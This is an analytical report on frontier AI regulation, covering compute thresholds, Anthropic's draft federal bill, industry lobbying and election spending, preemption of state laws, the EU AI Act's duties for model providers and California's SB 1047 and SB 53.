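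It also matters whether anyone could change the compute threshold. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft "remarkably rigid" and says that stronger rules would need an act of Congress. If raising the threshold would also need one, Appenzeller's warning about fixed numbers applies fully.

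Anthropic initially defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It later made concessions mainly to a different group of critics, safety advocates who thought the draft too weak, and promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds, but he meant the amount of harm that would justify action, which the draft took from California law. His remark leaves open which companies the bill should cover.

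### Risky models from small developers

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, makes the opposite complaint. Its paper *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) criticises both states for concentrating on large developers. It argues that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models with similar abilities, and that other companies can make a model more dangerous by modifying it after release. CCIA has a clear interest in this argument, since its largest members would bear duties that their smaller competitors escape. It opposed the California bill and asked New York's governor to veto that state's bill, rather than asking either state to cover small developers.

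Both complaints can be true of the same law. Suppose one startup spends $150 million training a video generation model with more than 10^26 operations, and another distils a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. A compute threshold alone covers the video company but misses the hacking model. Adding a revenue test would exempt the video company, but it would also exempt any startup whose large model is dangerous. Legislators can reduce this conflict by requiring little of small developers above the compute threshold and more of large ones, as SB 53 does. Neither change would bring the small hacking model under the law.

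Sacks wants to discipline AI developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of through an approval system, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe's new strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability needs no threshold because it applies to companies of any size, which would answer CCIA's complaint, and it requires little paperwork from a careful developer. But companies pay only after the harm is done, and a startup with a few million dollars could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Requiring startups to insure against one would bring back the fixed cost that Sacks wants to spare them.

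## The view that the largest firms escape

Many AI safety advocates share David Sacks's suspicion that the large developers are comfortable with the laws they have endorsed. Sacks thinks this is because the laws hurt smaller rivals, while the advocates think it is because the laws require so little. They argue that a law can apply to OpenAI or Google and still change nothing if the company already does what the law requires, if its lobbyists shaped the text, and if the industry blocks stronger rules elsewhere.

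### Duties a company already meets

There is good evidence that the duties are light. CSIS found that the laws that passed mirror existing industry practice, and Anthropic said much the same when it endorsed SB 53. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that after Governor Newsom signed that bill, OpenAI asked him to treat the company as compliant because it had already signed the EU's voluntary code of conduct for AI. OpenAI apparently expected the law to create little new work.

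A law that requires what companies already do can still matter, because companies can drop a voluntary practice. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework and a rival then releases a better model. Without a law, the developer can quietly skip the tests it promised. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so skipping the tests would be illegal. But the developer writes the framework itself and can weaken it later if it publishes its reasons.

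Critics of the disclosure laws can now cite Anthropic, one of the laws' main corporate supporters. In June 2026, nine months after California adopted SB 53, the company wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". According to The Decoder, Amodei called for mandatory testing and cited the company's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide.

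### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report how much they spend and on which subjects. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta again spent the most among the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group POGO.

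Those three companies, together with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

The filings do not include what a lobbyist asked for. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, and Anthropic's worked on export controls and military purchasing as well as safety standards. Nobody can tell from these totals how much money was spent lobbying on frontier laws, or how much went to each side.

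The companies' positions are clearer in California. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047, The New Republic reports, and eight of the state's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, which he did. Its successor, SB 53, became weaker after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). This sequence fits the critics' account, but Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 because he found the arguments against it convincing.

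The New Republic also notes that Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders of the California report that followed the veto, runs a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The disclosure is fair, but the report informed SB 53, and Marc Andreessen opposed California's efforts to regulate AI.

### Election money

The industry's investors and executives have put much larger sums into elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna,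 are also among its largest donors. The network's leaders describe it in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* as a counterforce to people who want to "erect a patchwork of regulation".

By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Official filings released in January had shown $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

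A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given that arm $40 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

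Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes donors on both sides, so it is a poor measure of how hard the industry is pushing for weaker rules. In May the group, which campaigns for stricter election-finance law, asked the Federal Election Commission to act against two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, alleging that they used shell companies to hide their spending (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

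The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so it isn't clear that the industry gained an ally by defeating Bores.

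The general election went badly for both networks. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by the last week of October, according to Sledge. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

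Still, the money may influence people who were not candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A state senator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could attract $8 million in opposition spending. This effect may be real, but the evidence for it is thin because bills that nobody wrote are hard to count. Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering weakening the RAISE Act, and the final text has the same thresholds as California's law. Any claim that the donors caused that change is an inference.

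### Preemption of state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law cancels or blocks state laws on the same matter, is central to this view because the binding American rules on frontier models are state laws. A weak federal law that preempted them could leave the largest companies with fewer duties than they have now.

The first attempts would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against including such a ban in a budget bill, and an attempt to add a ten-year ban to the annual defence bill also failed, according to The New Republic. President Trump then drafted an executive order that would cut funding to states with laws like SB 53. In the order he signed in December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money.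 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, pointed out that a president cannot nullify a state law by executive order. The order therefore depends on lawsuits and financial pressure.

The 2026 proposals would impose federal duties in return for preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Anthropic's draft became public in October. Hashim and Stanciuc report what the later texts would do.

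| Proposal | What it would block | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Laws on how people use and deploy AI; power to enforce the federal standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Child safety and some other laws |
| Anthropic's draft | State rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety, civil rights and whistleblower laws; liability under state common law |

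The June draft would have kept much of what the states require. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, a heavier penalty than California's $1 million per violation. Trahan's office described the state frontier laws as "federalized".

The critics worry mainly about later laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling". Illinois is an example of what he fears losing. It added outside audits to California's model less than a year after California acted. If Congress passed a preemptive law, no state could take a similar step until the preemption expired.

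### Blocking a model under Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft drew the strongest criticism because it would let the government block a dangerous model but make that power hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show a federal court that a catastrophic risk is imminent. The draft also covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and it bars every other agency from suspending a model.

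According to Hashim, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from an evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thinks the draft probably makes it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law.

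The draft's rules for evaluators drew a similar complaint. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act does include standards and licensing for evaluators.

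Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthropic's Anthony Cimino, who said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that officials never do. Cimino compared the process to urgent action on workplace safety, and said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. He also promised to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.

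Mowshowitz answers that the workplace safety law is a bad comparison for Anthropic, because it allows a court to issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He would let the government block a frontier model at once and argue about it afterwards because some AI disasters might be irreversible.

Anthropic has reason to worry about government abuse. Axios reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company that led to its models going offline. Hashim thinks the draft is the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. Court review is a reasonable protection, but a judge can protect a company from abuse and still weigh the harm on both sides, so the one-sided list of harms is hard to defend. Both Hashim and Mowshowitz conclude that Anthropic put its business interests first. The text is consistent with that motive,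 but also with careless drafting. Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

### How supporters of the laws reply

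Supporters point out that some large developers have asked for binding rules. Anthropic backed the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and OpenAI backed the one in Illinois. Critics can reply that companies only support rules that burden them little, but if they treat both support and opposition as signs of self-interest, no behaviour could count against their theory. A better test is whether a company supports a rule that would burden it.

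Anthropic's June proposal partly passes that test, because a government power to block dangerous models would first affect the companies with the most capable ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would still bring accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. The conditions in the October draft make the proposal weaker evidence of good faith.

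A single national rule also has advantages. A developer usually releases a model in every state at once, so fifty definitions of a frontier developer would require fifty legal analyses of the same model. So far, New York and Illinois have avoided most of this problem by copying California's thresholds. Since legal analysis is mostly a fixed cost, a single rule would also help a mid-sized developer much more than Google. Cimino notes that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. These are good arguments for preemption only if the federal rule is strong enough to replace what the states would have done. Anthropic's framework says that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one the framework proposes.

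Finally, supporters argue that disclosure produces evidence for later laws. Once companies publish their frameworks and report incidents, legislators can compare the frameworks and reports, and if a company breaks its commitments, they have a reason to impose firmer ones. Even Calvin values SB 53 as the first time an American jurisdiction has clearly taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously. But this evidence is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states could not step in, so only Congress could act.

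## The EU AI Act: who crosses the line and what follows

While American legislators argue over preemption, the largest developers already have binding duties in Europe. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the engine inside it. Only the rules for models use a compute threshold.

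### How the Act classifies a model

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission said in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that the Act's preamble associates with general ability. The consultation draft had set the computing threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that the models below 10^23 on its list of examples were academic and non-profit research projects,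 which it did not think the Act should cover.

At $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so many startups can reach the lower tier. But the 10^23 threshold is only a guide. The rules do not cover a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10^24 operations, and they can cover a smaller model with unusually broad abilities. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

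A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer that generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten must count the operations used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and artificial data that anyone can download.

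A company can also leave out the computing used to train the larger "teacher" model in distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* had described the Commission as favouring the opposite rule, but the final guidelines clearly allow the exclusion. A company could therefore distil a strong model from one trained with 10^26 operations, count only the computing used to generate the teacher's answers and train the smaller model on them, and stay under 10^25. It is less clear whether a company can do this with its own teacher, because the Commission treats whatever a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model.

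Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve their chips well before training, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing before the main run begins. The company that trains on 25,000 chips for 100 days would pass 10^25 operations on the twelfth day, but it would know this when it planned the run, so its two weeks would start then. The notification must give the amount of computing to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

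The developer can contest the presumption in the same notification, usually by citing actual or forecast benchmark results. Promising safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model still has the risks its safeguards are meant to control. The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

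This procedure partly answers David Sacks's objection that 10^25 operations is no longer the frontier. The Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability, so the case for exempting a 10^25 model should get stronger as the leading models improve. However, the developer's argument must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A startup with an ordinary model would have to pay for the benchmarks and the lawyers, a fixed compliance cost that would be negligible for Google.

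### Models below the threshold, and changes to it

To designate a model below 10^25 for the upper tier, the Commission must conclude that its abilities or its impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
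- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
- the number of registered end-users

American frontier laws have nothing like the last two criteria. A cheap model used by half of Europe's companies would have no special status under those laws, but the European Commission could place it in the upper tier. Officials have to find the model and make a case for each decision, so designation is not automatic. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

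The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, but the act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also use a delegated act to add other benchmarks to the compute test.

### What the two tiers require

The duties of ordinary providers are mainly about information, while providers in the upper tier must also look for dangers and reduce them.

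| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
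| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks, throughout its life | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption covers only models that anyone is free to obtain, use, change and redistribute without paying. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a user's business reaches a certain size. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but their licence requires such an agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading they would not get the exemption.

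Providers in the upper tier must address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, turns this into detailed commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one that requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing. Banks and other safety-critical industries organise themselves this way. A company with thousands of employees probably has people doing most of these jobs already, while Appenzeller's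 typical startup would have to spread them among seven people.

Neither the threshold nor the upper-tier duties depend on revenue or headcount. A startup that spent $14 million on a 10^25 FLOP training run would have the same legal duties as Google, whereas under California's law it would have none. The Commission has promised "particular consideration" to companies that had no upper-tier model on the market before August 2025, but this promise only concerns how it will use its powers and doesn't exempt them. Critics speaking for startups are therefore right on this point about the EU, though they are mostly wrong about California.

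### When another company modifies the model

Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that a company making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with all of the obligations. A company that modifies somebody else's model therefore becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. Using more than a third of the computing that went into the original indicates a significant change. A company adapting a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations could use up to 10^25 of its own without exceeding that threshold.

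Above that level, the company's duties depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the company has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If it was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the new version is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties.

The guidelines also deal with Appenzeller and Perault's complaint that a startup may not be able to find out how much computing the original developer used. If the startup does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, its limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for an upper-tier model and 3.3 × 10^22 for an ordinary one. A startup adapting a model that took 10^26 operations can spend about $46 million on computing before it becomes a provider if it knows that figure, but the limit may fall to about $4.6 million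 if the original developer keeps the figure secret. A large developer can therefore add to the burden on small companies that build on its models by withholding this information.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today. The rule therefore spares almost every small firm, but it also spares anyone who makes a model more dangerous with little computing. Removing the safety training from an open model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. The person who does so doesn't become a provider, so protection under the Act depends on the original developer having anticipated the problem. CCIA made the same criticism of the California and New York laws.

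A small firm can also become responsible for a model that it has not modified. If an American developer clearly excludes its model from the European market, and a European startup gets the model elsewhere and builds it into a product for sale in the EU, the Commission treats the startup as the model's provider. The startup would have to document a model that somebody else trained and, if the model was in the upper tier, also evaluate it for systemic risks. It can avoid this by choosing another supplier, but then it has fewer models to choose from.

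### Who is above the threshold and who signed the Code

The leading American developers are all far above 10^25, by a factor of about 100 according to Sacks. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that it estimated to be above 10^25, including some from the French startup Mistral. Tens of other models were approaching the threshold by April 2026, so the total is probably well over 50 now. These models come from far fewer companies, because each of the leading developers has several. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers only to a "small number" of providers in the upper tier.

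Signing the Code is voluntary and does not show that a company is above the threshold. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. The Commission's list has since shrunk to 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small or specialised firms, which probably need only the chapters on transparency and copyright.

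xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is relevant only to providers in the upper tier. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and it announced its refusal in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

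A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It has to explain how it does so, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. These incentives to sign are strongest for small companies, for which writing a separate justification would be expensive, and weakest for companies with large legal departments, such as Meta.

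The largest developers do benefit from the Act's timetable. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but a model that was already on the market has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so a company can keep improving a model it released in early 2025 without losing the extra time, as long as it does not begin a new main training run. This mostly helps companies that had large models on sale by August 2025, since a startup that releases its first model in 2026 gets no extra time.

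### High-risk uses and small firms

Small companies are more likely to come under the Act through its rules for high-risk AI systems. These cover AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, and AI used for purposes the Act lists. Hyperight's *EU's "Digital Omnibus" Passes* mentions biometrics, critical infrastructure and essential services, and the list also includes education and employment. The number of operations used in training does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

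A six-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet the Act's duties for high-risk products, even if it has never trained a model. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make sure that people can oversee the software, run a quality management system, assess the product against the rules before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. The company whose general-purpose model runs inside the software has none of these duties unless it sells a high-risk product itself. These duties depend on how the AI is used, so the small firm bears the heavier burden even though the large one built the more powerful technology.

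The small firm may need help from the large one to comply. If a company turns another provider's general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to hand over technical documentation and explain known failures. The provider can avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use clearly stating that customers must not make its system high-risk. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system has a separate duty to agree in writing what information and help it will provide.

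ACT, a trade group for app developers, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that it had told policymakers the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. The EU responded, in part, with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

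The relief depends on size. The Act treats a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. The Omnibus adds "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The new category is meant to keep a growing company from facing all the rules for large enterprises as soon as it hires its 250th employee.

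| Change in the Omnibus | Who benefits or is affected |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties start in December 2027 for listed uses (16 months later) and August 2028 for regulated products (a year later) | Every provider, of any size |
| Simplified technical documentation | Already available to small and medium-sized firms; now also small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Previously the smallest firms; now all small and medium-sized firms that are not part of a group |
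| Lower ceiling on fines | Already available to small and medium-sized firms; now also small mid-caps |
| Direct supervision by the Commission's AI Office, with inspections and daily penalties | Companies that build products on their own models, and very large online platforms and search engines |
| No change to the classification or duties of general-purpose models | Model developers |

Little of this relief reaches companies that train models, and fines are one example. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is usually €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for smaller firms it is whichever is lower. A company with €20 million in turnover therefore risks at most €600,000. If the same company breaks the rules for general-purpose models, the higher figure applies, so it risks up to €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover. The Commission would have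 to keep the fine proportionate, but the law sets no lower cap for small developers.

The delay helps some large companies more than small ones. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only once its maker significantly changes the design, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An established software company can put its recruitment product on sale before December 2027 and keep selling the same design for years. A startup that enters the market in 2028 with a competing product has to meet every requirement from its first sale. The European Union justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards, which is a real problem for every provider, but the exemption for existing products favors companies that entered the market earlier.

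### How far the largest firms escape in Europe

The EU AI Act covers the largest developers, contrary to the simplest version of the complaint. Its threshold is low enough to include all the leading ones, the Commission can designate a powerful model below it, and developers that refuse to sign the Code still have the same duties. A large company that only rents other developers' models remains outside these rules, and so, perhaps, does the developer of a strong distilled model that the Commission has not noticed.

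The complaint that the law requires little has some basis in the EU, though less than in the United States. The Act requires a developer to evaluate its model and reduce the risks it finds, whereas California's SB 53 mainly requires it to publish its plans and follow them. The Commission can demand access to a model, order changes and have it withdrawn from the market. But a company that follows the Code still writes its own safety framework, and how much it has to do depends on what the Commission accepts as adequate. OpenAI presumably considered the Code at least as demanding as SB 53, since it asked California to treat its signature on the Code as compliance.

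Companies influenced these rules, with mixed results. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, and the final Act does not. Later that year France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, a position that suited Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. The Act instead makes the duties compulsory and leaves only the Code voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties, including the model providers, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Omnibus then removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code and give it general validity across the EU. The official reason is that the codes have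 limited legal effect, but the change also means that the Commission can no longer use that power to extend the Code to a company like Meta.

Industry's clearest success is the delay to the high-risk rules. Critics justified the delay largely by the needs of small firms, but it helps large ones too. The Omnibus did not change the duties of companies that develop the most powerful models, so the delay does not help them in that role.

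It is not yet clear whether developers that break the rules will go unpunished, because the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

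## California's bills and the state laws that copied them

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed strict duties on a few developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but mainly requires disclosure. New York and Illinois then adopted SB 53's definitions almost unchanged, so definitions that California legislators chose late in their 2025 session now determine which companies have duties in three states.

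### SB 1047's thresholds

SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), requires the developer to calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation.

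At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so at first the compute threshold would have decided which models the bill covered. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $70 million, and only runs above about 1.4 × 10^26 operations would also meet the dollar threshold. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year, but it could not have changed the dollar threshold. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz stressed to worried startups that only another law could bring cheaper models under the bill. Appenzeller's "time bomb" warning therefore does not fit SB 1047 well.

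A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. That much computing costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the $10 million test would have mattered only if the price fell below about 50 cents. A startup that stayed below either threshold would have had no duties under the bill. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent versions made by others from causing disasters. This would have put the burden on the largest developers, as supporters of thresholds want, but it would also have given them a reason to stop releasing the open models that startups depend on.

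The definition of a "derivative" had a drafting flaw. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If somebody spent $1,000 stripping the safety training from an open model, the result would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A court might have read the clause more sensibly.

### The duties and the veto

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have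 checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

Some of the burden would have fallen on companies that don't train models. Anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, about that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

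SB 1047 came close to using compute as a first filter, because the developer's own assessment of each covered model determined whether it could release the model. But Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the threshold. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

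SB 1047 put its duties on the developer of the model, not on each business that used it, which weakens the complaint about basic functions. A shop running a customer-service chatbot on a covered model would have had nothing to file. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz attacked the alternative of regulating how models are used, arguing that the state cannot enforce limits on what users do with a dangerous system once it exists.

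Newsom's point about small models is more serious, and considerable evidence supports it. But it is an argument for covering small models as well, which Newsom did not propose. In the same sentence he worried about curtailing innovation, and a lower threshold would do that much more than SB 1047 would have. Leaving large models unregulated doesn't make small ones safer. The objection works only if a law about large models would have led legislators to neglect small ones, and Newsom gave no evidence of that in his veto message.

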